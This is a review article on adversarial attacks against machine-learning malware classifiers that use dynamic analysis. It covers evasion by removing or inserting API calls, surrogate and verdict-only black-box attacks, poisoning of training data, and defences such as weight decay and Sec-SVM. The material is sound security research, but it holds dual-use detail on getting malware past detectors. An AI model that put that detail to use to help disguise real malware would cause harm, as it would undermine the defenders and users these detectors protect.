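# Robustness of dynamic-analysis malware classifiers against evasion and poisoning attacks

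## How dynamic-analysis malware classifiers work and where they can be attacked

A malware classifier is a statistical model that sorts programs into malicious and benign. Engineers train it on labeled programs, and it then scores new ones. Security vendors turned to such models because there is so much new malware. *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences* (Qu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AV-TEST Institute, which tests antivirus products, recorded over 450,000 new malware variants a day in 2024. The older method uses signatures, which are patterns specific to malware that analysts have already studied, and these are slow to write.

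Static analysis reads a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what it does, including which files it opens, which processes it starts, and which other computers it contacts. A malware classifier can use evidence from either. Malware authors can attack both kinds of classifier by changing a malicious program until the trained model classifies it as benign (an evasion attack) or by corrupting the model's training data (a poisoning attack).

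### Why vendors run programs, and what it costs

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence of tests for a Windows program that no antivirus product has scanned before, such as an e-mail attachment. Blocklists and signatures come first because they are precise and take little compute. Static machine-learning models come next, and behavioural analysis is used for any program that remains undecided.

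Packing limits what static analysis can determine. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores the original in memory at run time, so a static tool finds little besides that routine. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined files that a security vendor had collected from customers over three years. At least 75% of the malicious files were packed, but so were up to half of the benign ones, since software companies use packers to protect their code from copying. Packing is therefore poor evidence of malice, yet static models tend to classify packed files as malicious. The team packed 613 Windows 10 system programs with a commercial packer and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of antivirus engines on each file. Of the 613 programs, 553 were flagged by at least five of the six engines that relied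 on static machine learning. In another test, the team encrypted whole programs with its own packer, and a static classifier trained on the results could not distinguish the malicious programs from the benign ones at all.

Running a packed program overcomes the packing, because the program has to restore its original code before that code can run. A recording of the program's behaviour therefore shows what the original code does.

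Dynamic features have a smaller advantage in some data than this reasoning suggests. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) compares the same type of model trained on static and on dynamic features, using malware from 670 families. The model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at best 1) of 0.957 with static features and 0.926 with dynamic features. Packing showed no correlation with accuracy, though only 22% of the malware used an off-the-shelf packer or protector. Dynamic features separated 69% of the families perfectly from benign software, compared with 36% for static features, but did badly on others, partly because many traces lacked the file, registry or process activity that the model needed. Kaya and colleagues object to the choice of samples because the benign programs came from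 a trusted repository and 93% of the malware was already recognised by at least 20 antivirus engines. The comparison doesn't show how well static features would work on the harder files that reach the last stage of a real product.

The attachment can run in an emulator, in a sandbox or on an endpoint. An emulator is software inside the antivirus engine that imitates a computer well enough to take a program through its first steps. *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (Stokes, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used a commercial engine of this type at Microsoft, which emulates a file before the real operating system executes it. A sandbox is a fuller imitation, normally a virtual machine that the vendor can reset after each run. An endpoint is the user's own computer, where the detector monitors the program as it runs.

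Sandboxes produce detailed records but are slow. Dambra and colleagues ran each sample for up to five minutes on a Windows 10 virtual machine, where they had installed popular applications and ordinary documents to make it look like a real user's desktop. Their recording software lengthened execution by 125% on average. Longer runs would add little, since Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021), in *Does Every Second Count?*, observed 98% of the executed basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch) within the first two minutes. The *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) describes 150 virtual machines on a single 96-core server, each running one sample for five minutes. Running without pause, that server could process 43,200 programs a day, and a vendor would need eleven such servers to run every one of AV-TEST's daily variants once. A large company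 can afford that, but the delay rules the sandbox out for live decisions, because a user who has just clicked on an attachment will not wait five minutes to open it.

Malware can also exploit the sandbox's time limit. *MLRan* (2025), a behavioural data set of ransomware, documents samples that sleep or run pointless code until the time is up. Other malware looks for signs of a virtual machine, such as instructions that take abnormally long, and behaves harmlessly when it finds them. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) reports that many researchers consider an undetectable virtual machine effectively impossible. Monitoring on the endpoint avoids the artificial environment, but the program is then already running on the user's machine, so if it is malware, the infection has begun. Traces recorded on endpoints can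 also differ greatly from those recorded in a sandbox.

### From a trace to numbers

Each run of a program produces a record called a trace. The most common entries in a trace are API calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system, together with their arguments. For example, Qu and colleagues reproduce a record of a call to LdrGetProcedureAddress, which a program uses to get the memory address of a library function from Windows. The arguments include the names of the library and the function, and the address that Windows returned.

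A model takes numbers as input, and there are two main ways to produce them. A made-up trace of five calls, with simplified names, serves as an example: OpenFile("notes.txt"), ReadFile, WriteFile, CloseFile, Connect("example.com"). The first method uses a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the trace and records a 1 for every yes. With eight questions, the result looks like this.

| Feature | Value |
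|---|---|
| 1. OpenFile occurs | 1 |
| 2. DeleteFile occurs | 0 |
| 3. OpenFile has "notes.txt" as its first argument | 1 |
| 4. Connect has "example.com" as its first argument | 1 |
| 5. OpenFile, ReadFile, WriteFile occur in a row | 1 |
| 6. ReadFile, WriteFile, CloseFile occur in a row | 1 |
| 7. WriteFile, CloseFile, Connect occur in a row | 1 |
| 8. ReadFile, GetTime, WriteFile occur in a row | 0 |

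The program is now represented by the vector (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0). In practice the vector is far longer and nearly all its entries are 0, so it is called a sparse binary vector. Stokes and colleagues started with tens of millions of possible features like these, along with text strings that the emulated program had unpacked in memory, and kept the 50,000 that were most informative about the label. The vector preserves order only within each three-call pattern and doesn't record how often a feature occurs, so a program that went through the same five calls a thousand times would produce the same eight numbers.

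The second method keeps the order of the calls. Each call name gets a number from a dictionary, so the trace might become 17, 22, 31, 4, 6. The model then replaces each number with an embedding, a short list of learned values that tends to be similar for calls with similar uses. A recurrent network processes the embeddings in order and updates a running summary at each step, while a transformer compares every position in the sequence with every other. Arguments can be added as further items in the sequence or as extra values attached to each call.

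More detail does not always give a classifier better evidence. When Qu and colleagues gave their models all the arguments, the models often relied on handles and virtual addresses, which are labels and memory locations that vary between executions because Windows assigns them afresh. An attacker would want a model to rely on such values because they have no necessary connection with what the malware does.

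### Score, threshold and error rates

The model turns the numbers into a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the program is to be malware. The vendor picks a threshold, and the verdict is "malicious" when the score reaches it.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of malware the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign programs it wrongly flags. Suppose five malicious programs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20, and five benign ones score 0.80, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05.

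| Threshold | Malware caught | TPR | Benign programs flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.15 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the example, that holds for 20 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

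Vendors need a very low FPR, at the far left of the ROC curve. On a network where users run 100,000 benign programs, an FPR of 1% means a thousand false alarms, any of which may lead the product to delete something important. Stokes and colleagues wanted an FPR of 0.01%, or ten alarms on the same network, while Kaya and colleagues report TPR at an FPR of 1%. Detection rates measured at such different FPRs are not comparable. Overall accuracy can also mislead. In the Microsoft tests, the network with a single hidden layer had the lowest error at a threshold of 0.5, about 1.14%, but its FPR jumped past 0.015%, so no threshold met the 0.01% target.

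### Two points of attack

In an evasion attack, the model stays fixed and the attacker changes the program submitted to it at test time. In the example above, the attacker whose malware scored 0.70 has to bring the score below 0.50. If the vendor has raised the threshold to 0.85 to eliminate false alarms, that program passes unchanged, and the one that scored 0.90 needs only a slight change. Other things being equal, a lower FPR makes evasion easier.

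Poisoning attacks target the training data. The attacker adds samples or corrupts labels so that the trained model misclassifies programs, even ones the attacker has not modified. Some attacks make the classifier less accurate overall, while backdoor attacks leave it working normally except on inputs that contain a pattern the attacker chose.

Attackers have an opening because vendors and researchers collect much of their training data from outside. They download samples from repositories to which volunteers contribute, or set up honeypots, which are machines designed to attract infection. Labelling by hand is impractical at this scale because an expert can need around ten hours to characterise one malicious file. Many projects therefore label files by how many antivirus engines on VirusTotal flag them. One rule that Raff and Nicholas describe treats a file as malware if more than 30% of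 the engines flag it, treats it as benign if none does, and discards the rest. Aghakhani and colleagues warn that, even without an attacker, harmless packed programs enter training sets as malware because the engines tend to flag packed files.

How much damage an attacker can do depends partly on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and threshold, and can calculate which features raise or lower the score. A black-box attacker has neither and works from the system's output, which may be scores or only verdicts. Other attackers have partial knowledge, such as the list of features but not the weights. According to Stokes and colleagues, an attacker's access to the model depends on where it runs. A classifier inside the antivirus program on a user's computer can be reverse engineered, while an attacker would probably have to break into the vendor's servers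 to reach one that runs there. Keeping the parameters secret gives only limited protection, because malware tuned against one model can also evade another, as *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) points out.

### Feature space and problem space

An attacker who knows the model can work out which numbers to change. Whether any real program would produce those numbers is a separate matter. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out the difference formally. The problem space *Z* contains the programs themselves, the feature space *X* contains the vectors, and a feature mapping φ turns a program *z* into its vector *x* = φ(*z*). Let *h*<sub>mal</sub> and *h*<sub>ben</sub> be the model's scores for the two classes. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that minimises

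*h*<sub>mal</sub>(*x* + δ) − *h*<sub>ben</sub>(*x* + δ), subject to δ ∈ Ω,

where Ω is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The attack succeeds once the difference falls below zero. A problem-space attack has to deliver an actual program *z*′ whose vector φ(*z*′) has the same effect.

This gap matters little for images. The features are pixel values or are computed from pixels by differentiable steps, and any grid of values between 0 and 255 is an image that the attacker can save and send. An attacker can't convert a feature vector back into a program in the same way. Many different programs share one vector, as when the five calls were repeated a thousand times. Some vectors match no program. In the first table, a 1 for feature 5 and a 0 for feature 1 would describe a program that both calls OpenFile and never calls it. The mapping from programs to vectors also has no usable gradient.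 *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) explains that gradient methods can therefore hardly generate the malware directly, so the attacker has to search among possible edits to the program.

An edit can also change features the attacker did not mean to change. Suppose the model treats feature 8 as a sign of benign software, and the attacker inserts a call to GetTime between ReadFile and WriteFile to switch it on. The insertion breaks up two existing patterns, so features 5 and 6 go to 0 and the vector becomes (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). These two unintended changes may help or hurt the attacker, who can find out only by running the new program or working through the consequences.

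Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint on a problem-space attack. The attacker can use only certain transformations. The result must look plausible to an analyst who inspects it, and the changes must survive preprocessing, such as dead-code removal. The result must also preserve the semantics of the original, which for malware means that it still runs and carries out its malicious function. This last constraint has no real counterpart in attacks on image classifiers, where an altered photograph of a cat only has to keep looking like a cat. Ransomware that no longer encrypts anything has failed even if it evades every classifier. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so attackers and researchers have to rely on tests.

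Attackers can work within these constraints. The same team generated working Android apps that evaded DREBIN, a well-known static detector, and a hardened version of it, typically within minutes per app. Static detectors, however, give attackers an easy option. Aghakhani and colleagues evaded the static detector they studied by injecting byte sequences common in benign files, which didn't change the malware's behaviour. Bytes that never execute don't affect a trace, so an attacker facing a dynamic classifier has to add calls that actually run or achieve the malicious purpose through different calls.

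Adding calls is easier than removing them, because harmless extra activity need not disturb the rest of the program. To remove a tell-tale call, an attacker has to find another way to do what it did. Stokes and colleagues assume that malware authors can do this, for instance by storing data in a file instead of the Windows registry. Their data set had more than 2.3 million files, so they could not rewrite the malware to check and altered only the feature vectors. They concede that removing important malicious content might turn the malware into a benign file. An attack success rate obtained this way therefore counts altered vectors, an unknown share of which may not correspond to working malware.

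## Evasion attacks on behavioural features and call sequences

Evasion is a serious threat only if it requires few changes, since each change to working malware takes effort and may break it. Stokes and colleagues measured this at Microsoft by editing feature vectors one entry at a time and counting how many vectors were then classified as benign. They used the same set-up to test weight decay, distillation and voting ensembles as defences. Later researchers attacked classifiers that use call sequences, and one team reran the altered malware to check whether it still evaded detection.

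### The Microsoft experiment

*Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Detection Models* (Stokes, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the conference version of the experiment, describes the data in more detail than the 2017 preprint. Microsoft's antivirus team supplied 4.5 million files that it had previously used to train production classifiers. The malware came from exchanges with other vendors, support cases and customers who had agreed to upload unknown files, and an analyst had generally examined it by hand. Many files produced identical feature vectors, so the researchers kept one file for each distinct vector. This left 2,373,671 files, 43.8% of them malware. The researchers set aside 580,756 of the remaining files for testing.

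Dropping files with duplicate vectors raised the error rate of the network with two hidden layers from 0.44% to 1.21%, presumably because many duplicates in the test data also occur in the training data.

Each vector has 50,000 binary features, which was still too many for the network, so the team compressed it to 4,000 numbers with a random projection. Each number is the sum of one random group of features minus the sum of another. By their formula, about 224 of the 50,000 features enter each number, and each feature enters about 18 of the numbers. The 4,000 numbers then pass through one to four hidden layers of 2,000 units each, and the network outputs the probability that the file is malware.

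Compression doesn't hinder the attacker, who is white-box and can calculate the effect of any of the original 50,000 features through the projection.

### The Jacobian and the six strategies

The attacker uses the Jacobian, which measures how much a model's output changes when each input changes slightly, to choose which feature to change. For a classifier with malware score *F*(*x*), the Jacobian contains the derivative ∂*F*/∂*x*<sub>j</sub> for each feature *j*. Slightly increasing a feature raises the malware score if its derivative is positive and lowers it if the derivative is negative. The attacker changes the most influential feature, scores the new vector, and recomputes the Jacobian before the next change.

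Stokes and colleagues compared six attack strategies. The attacker removes malicious indicators, adds benign ones, or alternates between removing and adding, and chooses the indicators either by the Jacobian's ranking or at random. The random versions still remove only malicious indicators and add only benign ones, so comparing them with the ranked versions shows how much the ranking helps the attacker.

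A made-up model with four features illustrates one step. The model adds up the weights of the features that are present, subtracts 0.5, and converts the result *z* into a score with *F* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). The derivative of *F* with respect to each feature is *F*(1 − *F*) times that feature's weight. The malware in this example has the first two features, with weights 2.0 and 1.0, so *z* = 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the score is 0.92.

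| Feature | Weight | Value | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to the registry | 2.0 | 1 | 0.140 |
| Contacts an unknown server | 1.0 | 1 | 0.070 |
| Opens the print dialog | −1.5 | 0 | −0.105 |
| Loads a font | −0.5 | 0 | −0.035 |

An attacker who removes indicators starts with the registry write, because it has the largest positive derivative. This lowers *z* to 0.5 and the score to 0.62, still above a threshold of 0.5. Removing the server contact as well lowers the score to 0.38, and the program is classified as benign. An attacker who only adds features starts with the print dialog, which lowers the score to 0.73, then adds the font, which lowers it to 0.62 and leaves nothing else to add. An attacker who alternates between removing and adding reaches 0.62 by removing the registry write, then 0.27 by adding the print dialog. An attacker who removes indicators at random has an even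 chance of starting with the server contact, which would leave the score at 0.82.

The derivatives only approximate the effect of flipping a feature. For the registry write, the predicted fall in the score is 0.14, but the score falls by 0.30, because a derivative describes a tiny change and a binary feature can only flip between 0 and 1. For the same reason, the team couldn't use the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers that shifts every pixel slightly at once. In the four-feature model, the ranking stays the same after each flip because it depends only on the weights. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one feature depends on which others are present, so the attacker has to recompute the ranking after every flip.

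### The result without a defence

The attacker could make up to 20 changes to each vector. Stokes and colleagues published the success rates only as charts, so the tops of the vertical axes give upper bounds. Against the undefended networks, even the best strategy succeeded on at most 30% of the attacked samples with one hidden layer, 18% with two and 12% with three or four.

Removing features worked better than adding them. The two most effective strategies were pure removal and alternating between removal and addition, and choosing features with the Jacobian worked better than choosing them at random. Removal's advantage was not obvious beforehand, because a sparse vector has tens of thousands of features to switch on and comparatively few to switch off. It suggests that a malicious verdict often depended on a small number of indicators. The researchers call the result fortunate for defenders,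 since removal may take a malware author more effort.

Networks with more hidden layers resisted evasion better, although they were no more accurate on unaltered files, where the error rate was 1.14% with one hidden layer and 1.16% with four. The experiment doesn't show why depth helped. An attacker may need to make more changes to reverse a deeper network's verdict. Alternatively, the deeper network's derivatives may predict the effect of each change less accurately, in which case an attacker with a better search method could undo part of the improvement.

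The researchers obtained these figures by altering feature vectors. They modified no malware and assumed that a malware author could re-engineer a program to remove an indicator. They also flipped each feature independently, whereas a single edit to a real program may change several. The bounds could therefore be too high or too low for real malware.

### Adding calls to a sequence

Attacks on sequence classifiers work mostly by adding calls, which is easier to do and to automate than removing them. Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers*, point out that removing a call safely requires analysing the malware's code by hand, which is too slow for large numbers of samples.

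The Microsoft result suggests that additions are the weaker option, but they can have more effect in a call sequence, because an inserted call pushes later calls back and separates calls that were adjacent. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) argue that a single call is not malicious or benign in itself, so the effect of an insertion depends on its position and on whether it disrupts a malicious stretch of the trace. The Microsoft experiment could not capture this effect because it switched on a benign feature and left the rest of the vector unchanged.

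Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) showed in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* that inserting calls can evade a black-box classifier. Their attacker knows which calls the classifier records but sees only its verdicts. The attacker submits sequences and trains a second model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the verdicts. Because the surrogate's parameters are known, the attacker can compute its Jacobian and use it to choose each inserted call. Sequences that fool the surrogate often fool the target as well, which is called transferability. To train the surrogate, the team started with only 70 recorded sequences and expanded them to 2,240 with synthetic variants.

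The team trained its own target classifiers on sandbox traces because it could find no commercial product of this type to test. Each classifier read a trace in windows of 140 calls and flagged the program if any window looked malicious. The team ran the attack on 18,000 malicious samples.

A year later, the group reduced the number of queries. Attacking a classifier through a surrogate took about 2,258 queries per sample, and a cloud service may charge for each query or block a client that sends too many. The new attack tests insertions directly on the target, without a surrogate. It makes at most 200 queries and adds at most 70 calls per window. The table gives each classifier's accuracy before any attack and the share of detected malware that each attack caused the classifier to label benign.

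| Target classifier | Accuracy before attack | Surrogate attack (2017) | Verdict-only attack (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 98.3% | 99.99% | 88.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 97.9% | 93.5% | 76.0% |
| Random forest | 98.9% | 99.4% | 89.4% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 91.1% | 71.5% | 58.8% |
| Logistic regression | 89.2% | 69.7% | 58.6% |
| Support vector machine | 86.2% | 70.9% | 60.2% |

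The two linear models, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, resisted better than the recurrent networks. Rosenberg and colleagues at first attributed this to the surrogate, a recurrent network whose decision boundary differs from a linear model's. But the second attack used no surrogate and still did worse against linear models, so the surrogate can't fully explain the difference. In the later paper, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest instead that many calls carry little weight in a linear model and that changing the context around a call affects it less. However, the three classifiers that resisted best were also the three least accurate in the table.

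With 200 queries and access to the LSTM's confidence score, the attack had a 97.5% success rate, about ten points higher than with verdicts alone. The choice of inserted calls mattered far more. The verdict-only attack reached the 88% in the table with calls from a generator trained to imitate benign traces, but only 42% with random calls. Even with the generator, this attack lengthened the traces by 22% on average, which slows the malware and could lead other monitoring tools to flag it.

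The verdict-only attack still succeeded in 74% of cases, with at most 35 additions per window, when the classifier read the arguments of the calls as well as their names. Combining different types of evidence worked better, as long as the attacker left one of them unaltered. When the 2017 team added text strings from the file to the classifier's inputs, the success rate of an attack on the calls alone fell from 96% to 46%. It rose again to 82% when the attacker altered both the calls and the strings. For the 2018 attack, the rate fell from 90% to 24%, then returned to 90%.

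All these success rates were measured on altered call sequences. The 2017 team also ran its modified samples to check that the original calls still occurred in the same order with the same results, but it reports sending only one of the new traces back to the classifier. The classifier labelled this trace, from a modified version of the WannaCry ransomware, as benign, and the program still encrypted files.

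### Running the modified malware again

Tarallo, a system by Digregorio and colleagues, works out what to add to a recorded sequence, produces a modified program, and runs that program in the sandbox to record a new trace. They count the attack as successful only if the detector classifies the new trace as benign.

According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), attacks on actual programs are almost always black-box because feature extraction has no usable gradient. Tarallo avoids this problem by only adding calls, which a program can be modified to execute. It uses the model's derivatives to choose a call and its position in the sequence. Less restricted edits are harder to translate into program changes. *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (2025) criticises two attacks on log-based detectors for rewriting the recorded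 data directly and giving little guidance on how to change a program to match.

Digregorio and colleagues first tested Tarallo on call sequences alone, using 2,708 malware samples caught by a recurrent detector with a reported accuracy of 97%. The attack had white-box access to the detector. Tarallo needed 27 added calls on average, and 12 or fewer for half the samples. The 2017 method of Rosenberg and colleagues needed 202 on average against the same detector. The 2017 method inserts each call at a random position, while Tarallo calculates which position will affect the output most. With additions limited to 20% of the trace, Tarallo succeeded on 97% of the samples, the 2017 method on 65%, and random insertion on 27%.

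Success varied more once the modified programs had to run. The paper's figure of up to 99% comes from the most favourable group of tests, in which the attacker could safely insert fewer than ten kinds of call into each program and additions were limited to 5% of the trace. In that group, 72 of 73 runs evaded the detector, but with five runs per program, these covered only about fifteen programs. Across programs with any number of usable calls, success ranged from 57% to 87%.

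The team tested a second recurrent detector, which also reads arguments, only as a black-box target. Tarallo's additions, chosen using the first detector, evaded the second in 47% to 63% of runs. These figures are hard to apply to a real product because the team measured them at an FPR between 10% and 32.5%, far above what a vendor could accept. The team had lowered the detection threshold to that point because, at the threshold its designers recommended for an FPR of 0.1%, the second detector did not reliably detect the original malware.

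The modified malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. The researchers ran each program five times before and five times after modification, then checked whether each call that appeared in every original run also appeared in at least one modified run. They regard 89% as a lower bound, because ordinary variation between runs can make an intact program look damaged. Requiring only one appearance, however, makes the check more lenient.

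### Why varying behaviour makes evasion harder

A program can behave differently each time it runs. Digregorio and colleagues list causes including the state of the network, the order in which the operating system schedules parallel threads, other running programs, and malware that lies dormant or makes random choices. An attacker may therefore plan insertions for a recorded trace that never occurs again.

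Suppose a detector flags a program when WriteFile directly follows Connect, and the attacker plans to insert a harmless call after the first Connect. In the recorded run, the server answers at once, so the inserted call separates the two. In the next run, the server is slow, and the program calls Connect three times before it writes. The inserted call follows the first Connect, but WriteFile still directly follows the third, so the detector flags the program.

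Digregorio and colleagues tried two ways to handle this. The simpler one records five runs and plans the additions on the longest, which contains the most information. The other goes through all the recordings, carrying the insertions from one to the next until every altered sequence passes as benign. Both continue after the score first drops below the threshold, to leave a margin for variation. The table shows the share of new runs that evaded the white-box detector, for programs with any number of usable calls.

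| Limit on added calls, as a share of the trace | Planned on the longest recording | Planned on all recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 87% |
| 20% | 57% | 75% |
| 120% | 57% | 65% |

Planning on all the recordings worked better at every limit, which supports the view that variation is an obstacle. It's less clear why a higher limit didn't help. The researchers attribute this to the extra insertions, each of which a change in behaviour can displace. But a higher limit also brings in programs that need more insertions, so the rows compare different sets of malware. The bottom right figure covers 1,571 runs and the top right figure only 723.

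The two planning methods also succeeded on different programs. In a test with the loosest limit, both methods could evade detection for only about 15% of the samples for which Tarallo found an evasive sequence. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that a working variant that evades a given detector may not exist. One attack may produce several variants of one sample and none of another. An average success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether an attacker with only one piece of malware can disguise it.

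The variation an attacker faces depends on where the malware runs. Kaya and colleagues found that traces from the same sandbox are almost always very similar, unlike traces from two endpoints. Digregorio and colleagues ran everything on Windows 7 virtual machines in their own sandbox, so an attacker who planned additions there would probably face more variation on users' computers. The malware could still go undetected, because Kaya and colleagues also found that a detector's score for the same malware can vary with its behaviour, and that some traces of unaltered malware pass as benign.

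## Weight decay and distillation against evasion

If a network's output changed less when its input changed, an attacker would have to alter more features to get malware past the threshold. Weight decay and defensive distillation are training methods meant to reduce this sensitivity, so neither slows down the finished model. Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft tested both on the same kind of network and against the same six attack strategies as before. The results were mixed, and simple algebra shows why neither method necessarily makes evasion harder.

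### The penalty on large weights

Training adjusts a network's weights to minimise a loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) gives the usual form:

loss(*w*) = cross-entropy(*w*) + (λ/2) ‖*w*‖²

The cross-entropy is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct label, ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative of the penalty with respect to a weight is λ times that weight, so each training step shrinks every weight by the same small fraction, in addition to the update from the cross-entropy. Engineers normally use weight decay to stop a network from fitting chance patterns in the training data. If λ is too small, the network may still overfit, and if λ is too large, the weights become too small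 to fit the data well.

Stokes and colleagues proposed weight decay as a defence because they conjectured that smaller weights give a smoother function, so a change in the input should move the output less. The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists weight regularisation among the recognised types of defence, but notes that researchers have evaluated the security of malware detectors empirically rather than rigorously.

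### Small weights and even weights

A linear model shows the gap in the argument. Suppose the model adds the weights of the features present in a program and flags the program if the total is at least 3.5. A malicious program has four features, with weights 3, 1, 1 and 1, so its total is 6. If the attacker removes the first feature, the total drops to 3 and the model no longer flags the program.

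Halving all the weights and the threshold does not change the model's verdicts. It halves each feature's effect, but it also halves the program's distance from the threshold, so removing one feature is still enough to evade detection. Spreading the same total weight evenly over the four features does help, because the attacker then has to remove two.

| Weights | Threshold | Total | After one removal | After two removals | Sum of squared weights |
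|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3.5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 9 |

Weight decay penalises the quantity in the last column. For a fixed total of 6, the even weights have the lower penalty, which supports the defence. But the halved, uneven weights have the lowest penalty and are no harder to evade than the original ones.

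The effect of weight decay also depends on the data. Suppose two calls always occur together in malware. Weights of 2 and 0 give the same total as weights of 1 and 1, but the squared weights add up to 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so weight decay favours the even split. But if only the first call is a reliable sign of malware, moving weight to the second makes the predictions worse, and a mild penalty will leave the weights uneven.

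Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, worked out a way to enforce even weights directly. They studied DREBIN, the static Android detector, which is a linear model. Their measure of sensitivity is the fall in the score per changed feature. If the attacker changes *K* binary features, then

fall in score / *K* ≤ average of the *K* largest |*w*<sub>j</sub>| ≤ max |*w*<sub>j</sub>|

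so a limit on the largest weight also limits what each change can achieve. To rule out the trick of halving everything, they first scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. The largest weight can then be anywhere between 1/*d*, when all *d* features count equally, and 1, when a single feature decides everything. In the example above, the uneven weights scale to a maximum of 0.5 and the even ones to 0.25.

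The standard DREBIN classifier is a support vector machine whose training objective already includes weight decay, in the form of the penalty ½‖*w*‖². Demontis and colleagues kept that penalty, added fixed upper and lower limits for every weight, and called the result Sec-SVM. At an FPR of 1%, a white-box attacker needed to change only two features to reduce the standard detector's detection rate to 60%, compared with fifteen for Sec-SVM. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the standard detector and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so the squared penalty alone had evidently left a few features with a great deal of influence.

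There is a theoretical reason for this. Demontis and colleagues cite a proof that training a support vector machine with a squared penalty on its weights is equivalent to training it without the penalty against worst-case noise that changes every feature slightly. Someone who edits malware instead changes a few features completely and leaves the rest alone. A penalty on the largest weight matches this kind of attack.

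Weight decay has a better record with image classifiers, perhaps because attacks on them often do change every pixel slightly. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) compares two versions of a small digit-recognition network and finds that the one with strong weight decay takes larger perturbations to fool, although it warns that weight decay is no panacea. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) judge weight decay superior to adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked samples. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), weight decay supplements adversarial training, and removing it lowers accuracy under attack by about five percentage points. These results provide little evidence about how well weight decay works against an attacker who flips twenty binary features.

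Sec-SVM, the version of DREBIN hardened with more even feature weights, detected slightly less malware than the standard version when there was no attack. Pierazzi and colleagues also got a lower AUC from their own implementation, though they attribute part of the loss to training that converged less well. Their automatically generated apps still evaded Sec-SVM, although this took more changes. Demontis and colleagues themselves point out that an attacker who changes enough features ends up with a vector almost identical to a benign one, and no choice of weights can separate the two.

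Sec-SVM gave more weight to signs of malware than to signs of benign software, so attacks on it mostly removed features, whereas attacks on the standard version mostly added them. This side effect may be useful for behavioural classifiers because removing features is harder than adding them.

*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) applied the strictest form of that idea to a neural network trained on the DREBIN data. It forbade negative weights, so that adding a feature could never lower the malware score. This stopped every attack that only added features, while the FPR rose from 0.21% to 0.75% and the share of missed malware stayed at 6.29%. As with Sec-SVM, the hard limit worked but a squared penalty did not; penalizing only the negative weights gave no meaningful resistance.

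### Weight decay in the Microsoft experiment

Stokes and colleagues trained networks with weight decay strengths of 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.01. Detection generally fell as the strength rose. The 2018 version of the paper describes the ROC curves for the two highest strengths as not acceptable, which leaves 0.0001 and 0.0005 as candidates for a real product.

Networks trained with the weaker weight decay penalty, 0.0001, resisted the attacks better than those trained with 0.0005. The axis on the charts of attack success ends at 30% for the undefended networks and for the 0.0001 penalty, and at 40% for the 0.0005 penalty. Plotting software usually ends an axis a little above the highest value, so the best attack probably succeeded more often against the stronger penalty than against no defence.

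The researchers' own statements about weight decay don't agree:

| Where | What it says about weight decay |
|---|---|
| Abstract, 2017 and 2018 | All three defences reduce the number of successful attacks compared with the undefended baseline |
| Results, 2017 | Weight decay is less effective than distillation at temperature 10, and less effective even than the undefended baseline |
| Conclusion, 2017 | Weight decay offers "little defense" |

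The 2018 version keeps the abstract's claim but drops the two unfavourable remarks. The charts in both versions provide the same kind of evidence, which fits the remarks better than the abstract's claim. Weight decay may have helped in some combinations of depth and attack strategy, but the abstract alone is not enough reason to count it as a defence.

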